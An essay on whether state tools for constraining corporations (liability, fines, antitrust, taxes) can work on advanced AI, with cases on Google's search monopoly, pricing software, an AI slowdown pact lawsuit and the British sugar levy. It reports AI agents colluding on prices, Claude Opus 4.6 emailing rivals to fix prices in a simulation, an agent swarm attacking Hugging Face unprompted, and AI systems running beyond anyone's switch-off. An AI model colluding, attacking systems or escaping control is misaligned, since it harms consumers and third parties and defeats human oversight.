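# State regulatory tools for constraining corporations, and whether they work on advanced AI

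## How states constrain firms, and why AI may differ

A corporation is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, separately from its owners and employees. States have many legal means, or *instruments*, of changing what corporations do. They can fine, tax and license corporations, order them to pay damages, split them up and require them to publish information.

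How much of this applies to advanced AI is disputed. Some argue that very little does, because AI's worst harms are still hypothetical, the technology moves faster than the institutions that would control it, and a trained model is a file that its holder can copy. Judging this argument requires understanding why regulatory tools work on firms, where they do.

### What a state can take hold of

In Britain before 1844, founding a company required a royal charter or an act of Parliament. The Joint Stock Companies Act 1844 let anyone register a company for a fee, and later law limited what shareholders could lose if the business failed. The science fiction writer Charles Stross recounts this history in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), the text of a talk he gave in December 2017, because he thinks of companies as an early form of AI.

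A registered company has assets that a court can seize, and officers (its directors and managers) who can lose their posts or go to prison. It also has a home jurisdiction, the state that keeps its registration and whose courts have authority over it, and a charter, the founding document on which its legal existence rests. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, stresses this last point in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025). He reminds policymakers that neither limited liability nor AI exists in a state of nature. People made both and can therefore set the terms on which companies use them.

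In practice, states constrain firms less than the law suggests. Large multinationals put their risky business into subsidiaries, often offshore, which may own too little to compensate a victim who wins in court. Strine wants courts to follow the chain of ownership upwards until they reach an entity with human investors, human governors and enough money to pay, and to make the individual investors pay if no such entity exists. He lists tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline as products whose makers caused great damage, and observes that shareholders often recover more than they invested from companies that never fully compensate society for the harm. These tools have a mixed record on ordinary firms, so it would be unfair to expect a perfect one on AI.

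The main instruments differ in what they act on and in whether they need to wait for harm.

| Instrument | What it acts on | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust law | Market power, mergers, agreements between competitors | Before, for mergers; after, for most other conduct |
| Liability | The assets of whoever caused the harm | After |
| Fines | The assets of whoever broke a rule | Before, if the rule forbids a dangerous act; after, if it punishes the result |
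| Criminal penalties for officers | The liberty and careers of managers | After a breach, with or without harm |
| Licensing | Permission to operate | Before; the state can also withdraw the licence afterwards |
| Corrective tax | The price of each unit of an activity | While the activity goes on |
| Disclosure and audit duties | What regulators, investors and the public know | Mostly before |
| Control of inputs | Materials or equipment that the activity needs | Before |

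A corrective (or Pigouvian) tax equals the harm that an activity does to other people. Control of inputs works best at a choke point, a place that the activity must pass through and where a state can therefore stop it. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under fault-based liability it pays only if it was careless. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, an entry in an economics dictionary, point out that a driver has a reason to drive fewer miles if he must pay for all the harm he causes, but not if he only has to be careful. Similarly, a factory that owes nothing for the remaining harm once it meets its safety standard has no such reason to produce less.

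Using liability and regulation together generally works better than relying on either, because they fail for different reasons. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four considerations for choosing between suing after an accident and regulating before it: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) builds these into a formal model. In the model, regulators err because they know too little about the risk, while liability falls short because some firms escape suit and others cannot pay.

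### The deterrence condition

Most of the instruments work by threat, and a threat works only if it costs the offender more than the offence brings in. Write *p* for the probability of a sanction, *s* for its size and *g* for the gain. A firm that cares only about money, and is indifferent to risk, will refrain when

$$p \times s > g.$$

The idea that a fine deters only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and Gary Becker revived it in 1968. Suppose a firm can save $10 million by skipping a safety test, and inspectors catch one such firm in five. A $40 million fine would not deter the firm, because it would pay only $8 million on average, $2 million less than the test costs. The fine has to exceed $50 million to make skipping the test more expensive than running it. If the whole firm is worth only $30 million, no fine will deter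 it unless the authority raises the chance of detection above one in three.

Court errors weaken deterrence further. Suppose that, among the firms inspectors investigate, courts wrongly acquit one guilty firm in ten and wrongly convict one innocent firm in ten. Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence too, because a firm that may be fined anyway gains less by obeying the law. Polinsky and Shavell's formula reduces the expected fine by the sum of the two error rates, so the authority gets only 80 per cent of the deterrence it had, and the fine needed in the example rises from $50 million to $62.5 million.

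An authority can use the inequality to work out how to stop an act, but not whether it should. For that, the textbook answer is to set the fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If skipping the test does $15 million of harm to others and the chance of detection is 20%, the fine should be $75 million. The firm then expects to pay $15 million, equal to the harm, and will skip the test only if doing so is worth more than that.

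This arithmetic depends on four practical conditions. There must be an identifiable target, because *p* is zero if nobody can establish who did the act. The target must have something to lose, because the sanction cannot exceed what it has in money, liberty or permission to trade. Authorities need time to detect and respond, because investigations and trials take months or years, and a penalty that arrives once the harm is past repair does not serve its main purpose. The state also needs reach over the activity, because a fine that no court can collect counts as zero. The first two conditions closely resemble items on Shavell's list. Time and reach are not on it, perhaps because the hazards he had in mind, to health and the environment, mostly stay where they are.

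Some sanctions work even if they deter no one. Prison keeps a burglar off the streets whether or not he fears it, and a business that loses its licence stops trading. Polinsky and Shavell call this incapacitation, and they note that it can justify a heavy sanction even against people whom threats do not deter. A fine probably would not deter an AI system, but switching the system off works regardless, if somebody knows where it is running and has the power to do it.

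### Corporations as slow AI

Stross told the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig, that artificial intelligence arrived sometime between 1553 and 1844, as the "very old, very slow" AIs that people call corporations. A company has goals and acts on them, and it can replace any of its staff, much as a body replaces cells. Whatever it officially makes, it also has to bring in revenue to survive. Stross compared this with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips converts everything within reach into them.

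Stross saw regulatory agencies as the tool that political systems use to keep such maximisers in check. He credited regulation with making cars safer, since cars in the 1950s did not come with seat belts as standard and those in the 1970s had no crumple zones, though he noted that road accidents still kill about one and a quarter million people a year. But he thought regulators could fail in two ways. An industry can capture its regulator, because the people who understand a complicated business tend to come from it, or the rules can come too late. He thought the European rule that made websites warn visitors about cookies, the small files that track them, would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996, but it arrived in 2011. The European Court of Justice did not rule that Uber was a taxi service until eight years after the company's founding, and Uber was undercutting taxi drivers in the meantime.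 Stross expected human law to do even worse against true AIs, because they would change too fast for it to keep up.

In the same month, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) drew a similar comparison in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* but reached a different conclusion. Elon Musk had been warning of an AI that sets out to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought the technology industry behaved the same way. He argued that the imaginary AI and corporations both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether the present course is a good idea. Corporate managers may have it as individuals, but the market does not reward them for using it, so the public looks to government for outside restraint. Chiang thought the internet industry had almost no such restraint. He did not believe in the AI catastrophe and worried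 about the companies instead.

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) replied that this last step does not follow. He agreed that a company and a hypothetical superintelligence both optimise hard for one thing and ignore the rest of what people value. But fusion power plants resemble stars, and nobody concludes that fusion power will never exist. The same objection applies to anyone who reasons from the likeness to a policy. Knowing that two things have similarly narrow goals is little help in predicting whether what restrains one will restrain the other, which depends on how the restraint works.

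*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on Arbital, a wiki about making advanced AI safe, compares companies with superintelligent AI. Companies do well at work that splits into many parallel parts, such as designing an airliner, but no better than their best employee at work that does not. Garry Kasparov, for example, won when he played chess against the rest of the world. Hiring more staff does not make any of them think faster, so a company has no basic advantage in speed over the humans in it. Much of the pressure to comply with regulation also falls on directors and managers personally. A chief executive can face prosecution or public disgrace whatever happens to earnings. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who arranged it would bear the legal risk and collect only some of the benefit. According to Arbital, a paperclip maximiser would differ in several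 ways, including thinking much faster and being able to run perfectly cooperative copies of itself.

AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories. Firms come close to collective superintelligence, in which many minds together outdo any single one. They lack speed superintelligence, because no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack quality superintelligence, because ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity. A big company can get through an enormous amount of work, but each decision takes as long as the slowest person who has to approve it, and that delay gives governments a chance to keep up.

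These replies weaken the reassurance that the analogy offers. However, they compare firms with a machine that far exceeds human ability and has no human managers to obstruct it. Existing AI systems belong to companies whose directors a court can summon.

### The argument against transfer

Given the four conditions, the argument that these instruments will not work on AI depends on three premises, one for each property.

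1. AI's worst harms are hypothetical. Nobody has yet suffered them, so there is no damage to sue over, and no record of losses from which to set a fine, a tax or a safety standard.
2. AI is fast. By the time an authority has noticed a problem and decided what to do, the harm is complete or the rule is out of date.
3. AI is copyable. A state that acts against one holder of a model leaves every other copy in working order.

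If all three are true, and nothing else makes up for them, instruments designed for firms will fail on advanced AI.

Hypothetical harm is a problem for liability, but several instruments in the table can be used before any harm occurs. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. A state can fine the company after the tank bursts, or it can fine the company for having the tank. Suppose a substandard tank has a one in a hundred chance of a spill costing $500 million. If inspectors always find such tanks, a $5 million fine for having one gives the company the same incentive as a $500 million bill after a spill, and a mid-sized company could pay it. This is a strong reason to act early on dangers that would ruin whoever caused them. Economists call a party that cannot pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof, and even a rich AI developer may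 be judgment-proof against the worst outcomes.

The probability of harm from advanced AI is hard to estimate. Engineers know roughly how often tanks burst, but no comparable record exists for AI systems that help someone make a weapon or escape their operators' control, and estimates of such risks differ enormously. Polinsky and Shavell cite as an advantage of sanctions imposed after harm occurs that actual harm is easier to measure than expected harm. The uncertainty is therefore most serious for instruments that need a figure for expected harm, such as a corrective tax. A duty to run tests and publish the results requires much less information, and may eventually provide the missing figures.

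The argument tends to conflate two meanings of "fast", how quickly an AI acts and how quickly new models replace the ones the rules were written for. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction, can take thousands of steps while an official reads the first complaint. Arbital's machine that outruns human reaction is an example of fast action, while Stross's cookie rule is about fast progress. Safeguards against fast action have to be in place beforehand and work automatically, because no inspector will arrive in time. Laws that a regulator can update without going back to parliament help with fast progress, and a slow but competent institution may cope well with it.

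It is also unclear whom these tools are supposed to act on. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, has the assets, officers, home jurisdiction and charter that make a firm governable. An AI system has none of these, so a state has no property to take from it and nobody to imprison. The argument that the tools do not transfer to AI is therefore much weaker for developers than for sanctions on the system itself, where it is very strong and would be even if AI were slow and impossible to copy.

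In the standard economic analysis of enforcement, when an employee does harm and cannot pay, fining only the employee lets employee and employer together escape part of the penalty. The fine should therefore fall on the employer, who then has reason to choose and supervise staff carefully. If an AI agent is treated as the employee and its developer as the employer, the same reasoning supports fining the developer. Strine reaches a similar position on legal grounds. He would hold companies that use AI strictly liable at first, and would count ignorance of how the system works against them. But Polinsky and Shavell also recommend the threat of prison for employees with few assets, and software cannot be imprisoned. Control of the agent would therefore depend entirely on the developer's supervision, which assumes the developer is still able to supervise it.

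### Where the model runs

Whether states can constrain AI the way they constrain firms depends on who holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A hosted model runs only on servers that its developer or the developer's partners control, so customers can use it without receiving the weights. All four conditions can hold: the developer is known, has a great deal to lose, keeps records of use, and can change or end the service for every customer at once, as happened in 2026 when Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn. Speed remains a problem because an agent can do damage before anyone at the company looks. Copying is a problem only if somebody steals the weights.

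The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. A state can still regulate the decision to publish and punish the developer for it afterwards, because the developer is identifiable and has something to lose. But neither the state nor the developer can recall the copies, and controlling how people use them would require finding each user separately. Some users will be large firms that rent computers from well-known suppliers, and ordinary law can deal with those. Others will be individuals with their own machines in countries that do not cooperate.

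An uncontrolled system is an AI system running where no firm or person can switch it off. The state can use deterrence only if a person started the system and the authorities can trace them. Otherwise it can only try to incapacitate the system, by acting through the owners of the computers, networks and power supplies that the system uses. The argument that tools for constraining corporations don't transfer to AI is most persuasive for these systems. Its supporters sometimes write as if all advanced AI were already uncontrolled, which overlooks the chance to regulate a model while it is still on its developer's servers.

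### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this worry is out of proportion. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which will change a great deal, but slowly, and which people can govern by familiar means. They distinguish progress in methods, such as a more capable model, from building useful products with those methods, and both from adoption, when organisations rearrange their work around the products. Methods may advance quickly, but adoption has to wait for people to learn, for firms to reorganise and for someone to accept responsibility when things go wrong, and it is slowest where errors can kill people. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. On this view, institutions have time to respond, and ordinary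 sector-by-sector regulation should largely be enough.

They are also wary of drastic measures against speculative dangers. They would focus instead on resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage from many kinds of failure, whatever the cause. They worry less about copying than others do, because they would place many of those defences downstream of the model, such as email filters that can catch a fraudulent message no matter which model wrote it.

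This is a persuasive answer to the worry about pace of progress. A hospital cannot adopt a diagnostic system faster than its staff, insurers and regulators allow, and any of them can refuse. The argument is less persuasive about speed of action, because an agent that breaks into computers does not need the economy to adopt it first. One reckless or malicious operator can cause harm with it, including to people who have never bought an AI product. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that such an operator still faces ordinary security measures, and that defenders have AI too. That may be right, but it depends on defenders keeping pace with attackers, and slow adoption by hospitals and water companies would then put defenders at a disadvantage.

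## Antitrust: Google's search monopoly and pricing software

Antitrust law limits market power, a firm's ability to raise prices or neglect quality without losing customers to a rival. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It also forbids firms from acquiring or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals. The Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition. A monopoly is legal if the firm won it with a better product, so most monopoly cases depend on how the firm got and keeps its customers.

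A court can order a guilty firm to change its conduct, for example by dropping exclusive contracts. It can also make the firm share data that rivals need, or break the firm up, as happened to Standard Oil in 1911. Somebody has to police a conduct order for years, and the firm has a strong incentive to comply as little as it can. A break-up needs less policing but is very hard to undo if the court has misjudged the market. Executives who fix prices can go to prison, and victims of antitrust violations can sue for three times what they lost.

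### United States v. Google

Google is easy to identify, has a lot to lose and is subject to American courts, so the search case mainly tested whether a court could act in time.

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 over its contracts for distributing its search engine, as PPC Land recounts. Google was paying Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and others more than $26 billion a year to make its search engine the default, which few people change. A rival without default placement handles fewer searches, so it learns less about which results people click on, and its results stay worse.

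After a nine-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. According to the American Antitrust Institute, which supports the ruling, he found that the payments depended on Google being the exclusive default and closed off a substantial share of the market. Google maintains that it won "fair and square". It argues in its appeal, as described in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience and because they stood to earn the most advertising revenue. Since both reasons applied, it is difficult to tell how much of Google's success came from quality and how much from payment.

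Judge Mehta announced remedies in September 2025 that gave the government much less than it wanted. He entered the final judgment, which lasts six years, on 5 December 2025.

| What the government asked for | What the judge decided |
|---|---|
| Sale of the Chrome browser | Refused |
| A ban on paying for default placement | Refused, but Google may not demand exclusivity, and default contracts may last only a year |
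| Search data for competitors | Granted in part: some data from Google's index of the web and on how people use its results |
| Google's search results for competitors to show their own users (syndication) | Granted in a narrower form |
| Limits on contracts for AI products | Granted: the ban on exclusive deals covers Google's Gemini app |

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, two years after the complaint, and generative AI played little part in the 2023 trial. By the remedies hearings in spring 2025 it was central, and Judge Mehta wrote that it had changed the course of the case. He extended the contract limits to Google's AI app because Google could otherwise have bought the default position for AI assistants, as it had for search. But he was reluctant to restructure the market himself, because AI companies were attracting enormous investment and looked more likely to challenge Google than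 any conventional search engine had in years.

The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), which supports Google in the appeal, objects to the first of these moves. WLF's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) argues that the judge exceeded his powers by regulating generative AI markets that the trial never examined. The objection has some merit, because nobody has proved that Google has a monopoly in AI. But if courts could restrain a firm only in the products it sold when the government sued, a fast-moving firm could repeat the offence in its next product and wait for another five-year case. Judges have long written orders that stop a firm from achieving the same result by other means, and this flexibility makes up for some of the law's slowness.

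Google appealed in January 2026, asking the court to throw out the whole finding. The Justice Department and the states cross-appealed on 3 February because the ruling imposed only modest limits on Google's contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). The states want the appeals court to ban all payments for default status. *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (Dreid, 2026) quotes their warning that Google otherwise remains free to buy future defaults with the proceeds of its past misconduct. The court had not scheduled oral argument when the government filed its final brief on 21 October 2026, though both sides had asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

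Google also asked to suspend some of the remedies during the appeal. Judge Mehta refused on 7 May 2026 because Google had not shown imminent irreparable harm (Legal 500, *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*, 2026). At a hearing on 30 October, nearly a year after his final order, he expressed concern that it was taking too long to get the data and the syndicated results to competitors (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). Some caution about the data is reasonable, since a competitor that had copied it would keep what it had learned even if Google won the appeal.

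American judges seem reluctant to break up technology companies. In April 2025, in a separate case about Google's advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had broken the law. The government asked her to make Google sell its ad exchange, but she declined in September 2026. Instead, she ordered Google to make its tools work with an open industry standard, let publishers export their data and stop favouring its own products in bidding. She also required six years of outside monitoring.

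A court has thus limited one of the largest AI developers without requiring proof that AI is dangerous, and before that developer dominated AI. More than six years after the complaint, the remedies are still not fully working. Google kept the contracts and the money they brought in for most of that time.

### High prices without an agreement

Monopoly law applies to what a single firm does. The Sherman Act's other main prohibition applies only to agreements between firms, which can be very hard to prove when software sets the prices.

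Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If both charge a high price, each makes $1,000 a day. A station that undercuts the other takes all the customers and makes about $2,000 a day, until the other responds and a price war leaves both with no profit. Suppose also that each owner considers profits over the next 60 days. If the rival takes 40 days to react, undercutting brings in an extra $40,000 and then costs $20,000 in lost profit, so it pays. If the rival's software reacts within an hour, undercutting brings in about $42 and costs nearly $60,000. Both owners will therefore keep the price high without needing to speak to each other.

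Economists call this tacit collusion. It harms customers as much as a secret deal would, but it is generally legal in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs cannot start a conspiracy case merely by showing that competitors behaved alike. They need facts that suggest an agreement. The rule is sensible because a court could hardly order a petrol station to ignore the prices across the road when it sets its own.

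Fast software therefore makes high prices easier to sustain and removes the meetings and phone calls that prosecutors normally rely on as evidence. In the deterrence condition, the gain *g* rises and the probability of a sanction *p* falls.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that quite simple pricing programs can learn to collude by themselves. The programs competed in a simulated market and learned by trial and error, with no means of communicating and no instruction to cooperate. Their profits typically ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, then both gradually returned to the high price. But learning took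 hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that never changed, conditions few real sellers would have.

Language models do not need that training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, put two pricing agents based on GPT-4 into a similar market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent read its instructions, the history of prices and profits, and its own earlier notes. Two versions of the instructions were tested. Both told the agent to pursue long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion, but one added a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both versions, and much closer to the monopoly level without the reminder. The agents' notes included concerns about starting a price war, and these concerns helped keep prices up.

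GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later work has studied agents that can communicate with each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could exchange messages, and that this tendency varied by model. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, described a simulation in which several agents ran competing vending machines. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 emailed its competitors to propose common prices, including $2.50 for standard items, and congratulated itself when they went along. This is an anecdote from a game whose only goal was to make money, but such behavior is easier for the law to address than that of the 2020 programs that did not communicate, because emails to rivals about prices are the kind of evidence prosecutors look for.

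The main real case so far, RealPage, also involved something close to communication. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it private information about their leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. On this account, the landlords did not need to contact each other, because each knew the others were contributing data to the same system.

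RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to stop its software from using competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and to train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. It also agreed to redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. The department has also settled with five large landlords. The latest, Pinnacle, agreed in September 2026 to stop using software that relies on other landlords' sensitive data. Because these settlements carry no fine, they do little to deter other firms. Tenants' private lawsuits do more, and Greystar, the country's largest landlord, agreed in 2025 to pay $50 million to settle one.

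American courts disagree about how much plaintiffs have to show. Legal 500 compares two cases over hotel-pricing software from Cendyn. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of a suit against casino hotels in Las Vegas. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived one against casino hotels in Atlantic City. The Atlantic City plaintiffs alleged that the hotels pooled current, private data on prices and occupancy, that each knew the others did so, and that they mostly followed the software's recommendations. The two sets of plaintiffs made different allegations, so the rulings may be compatible, but a company deciding whether to buy such software has little idea which uses of it are legal.

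Some states have changed the law instead of waiting for the courts. In 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates between them. The law treats a landlord who does so knowingly or recklessly as party to an unlawful agreement. A California law in force since January 2026 applies to all industries. It covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, and it forbids using one as part of a conspiracy or coercing others to adopt its recommendations. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs need not allege facts that rule out independent action.

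These measures work best when competitors share a vendor. The government could change the behaviour of thousands of landlords by changing RealPage's product. If every landlord instead downloaded the same open-weight model and told it to maximise profit using rivals' publicly advertised rents, there would be no vendor to sue, no private data to protect, and probably no agreement. A regulator would have to restrict the pricing itself, perhaps by limiting how often sellers may change their prices. In the petrol station example, letting each station change its price only every 40 days would make undercutting profitable again, though prices in a real market would then respond more slowly to changes in cost.

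### Agreeing to slow down

Antitrust law keeps AI developers competing, and some of the people who run them now say they are competing too fast. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the difficulty in its title. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest.

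Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more specific proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said he was convinced because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that developers first give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would finally seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

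Anthropic committed to the evaluators by itself. Limits on progress are legally much riskier because they would require rivals to agree. Amodei acknowledged this, writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The law firm Holland & Knight also warns, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, that a court could treat a promise to slow down together as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or innovation.

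Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei on the day he published. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of all such subscribers. They say a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they object to competitors replacing individual accountability with collective restraint.

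The plaintiffs may have trouble proving that an agreement exists. The executives endorsed an idea in their posts but did not commit any company to a date or a limit. Their public statements may not have led to any coordination, whereas the pricing programs coordinated without communicating. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. Another federal judge, Rita Lin, recently dismissed a suit by consumers who said that Google's default contracts had held back innovation in search, because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers would similarly have to show what models they would have had without the alleged pact. That harm is hypothetical, which makes it difficult to sue developers for being cautious, just as it is difficult to hold them liable for the hypothetical harms of dangerous AI.

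If the companies did sign a real agreement, safety might be a poor defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself could be the problem. There is also good reason to be suspicious when an industry agrees to hold technology back. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to do so.

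Officials have responded coolly to the idea of a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust authorities, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he was giving a personal opinion and worried that established firms would use both to keep out challengers. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, made the same complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The breadth of the companies' request has not helped their case. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies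 have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

Another objection is that nobody needs a waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said this about the safety talks his company was already holding with Anthropic and Google. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that several existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

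They are probably right about most safety work, but much less clearly right about the pace of development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the usual precedent is a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Developers that warn each other about a way to break their models' safeguards are doing something very similar. Agreeing to postpone their next models is different, and the statement does not settle whether they may do so. Lawfare, a website on law and security, describes a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the problem, since at least one leading developer has said it would expect to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same.

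No authority appears to have offered an exemption or published guidance on agreements about the pace of AI development. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has invited any AI company with a concern to discuss it. The department can also tell firms whether it would challenge a plan, through a procedure called business review, and it is reportedly considering new guidance. On 17 November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. The department issued AI guidance on 3 December, but *Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the guidance tells prosecutors how to judge companies' compliance programmes.

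US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that the proposal has become part of the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would protect companies that share warnings but would not change the legal status of agreements to slow down AI development.

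*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) argued ten months before the lawsuit that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial collaboration. One remedy under discussion, described in Lawfare, is for the authorities to announce that they will weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith safety research instead of condemning it automatically. That would reassure companies about the government, but even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, subscribers still could. Only Congress can protect companies from private claims for triple damages.

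Congress could also set the pace itself. A company that obeys a statutory limit needs no agreement with its competitors, and even the plaintiffs in *Buist* do not object to AI companies asking for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. This would avoid most of the antitrust problem, but laws take time to pass, which is why in September Amodei had wanted companies to start working together voluntarily.

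## Taxation: the British sugar levy, Apple in Ireland and proposals to tax AI

A legislature that does not want to set a limit itself can use a corrective tax, which charges firms for the harm each unit of an activity does to others and lets them decide how much of it to do. Suppose two factories each discharge 100 tonnes of waste a year into a river, and each tonne does $100 of harm downstream. One factory can clean its waste for $40 a tonne, the other for $160. Under a tax of $100 a tonne, the first cleans all its waste for $4,000 and the second pays the tax. A rule that made each factory halve its discharge would also keep 100 tonnes out of the river, but the cleaning would cost $10,000 because the second factory would have to do half of it.

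The authority needs to know the harm per tonne and be able to count the tonnes, but it does not need to know what cleaning costs either factory. Damages also put a price on harm, but a court works out the amount after the harm has happened, for a particular victim.

### The soft drinks levy

In March 2016 the British government announced a levy, starting in April 2018, on companies that make or import soft drinks with added sugar. Brogaard and Vyas (2026) give two economic grounds for such a tax in *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*. First, drinkers do not pay the full cost of treating the illnesses that sugar contributes to, because the public health service pays much of it. Second, many drinkers, especially children, underestimate the harm to their own future health.

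The levy has tiers. The latest rates come from the UK government's *Check if your drink is liable for the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*.

| Sugar per 100 ml | Levy per litre in 2018 | Levy per litre from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 g | None | None |
| 5 g to less than 8 g | 18p | 20.8p |
| 8 g or more | 24p | 27.8p |

The levy's tiers concentrate the incentive to cut sugar at two thresholds, whereas a textbook corrective tax would charge for every gram. In 2018, a company saved 18p a litre in tax by cutting a drink's sugar from 5 grams to 4.9, but saved no more by removing the rest.

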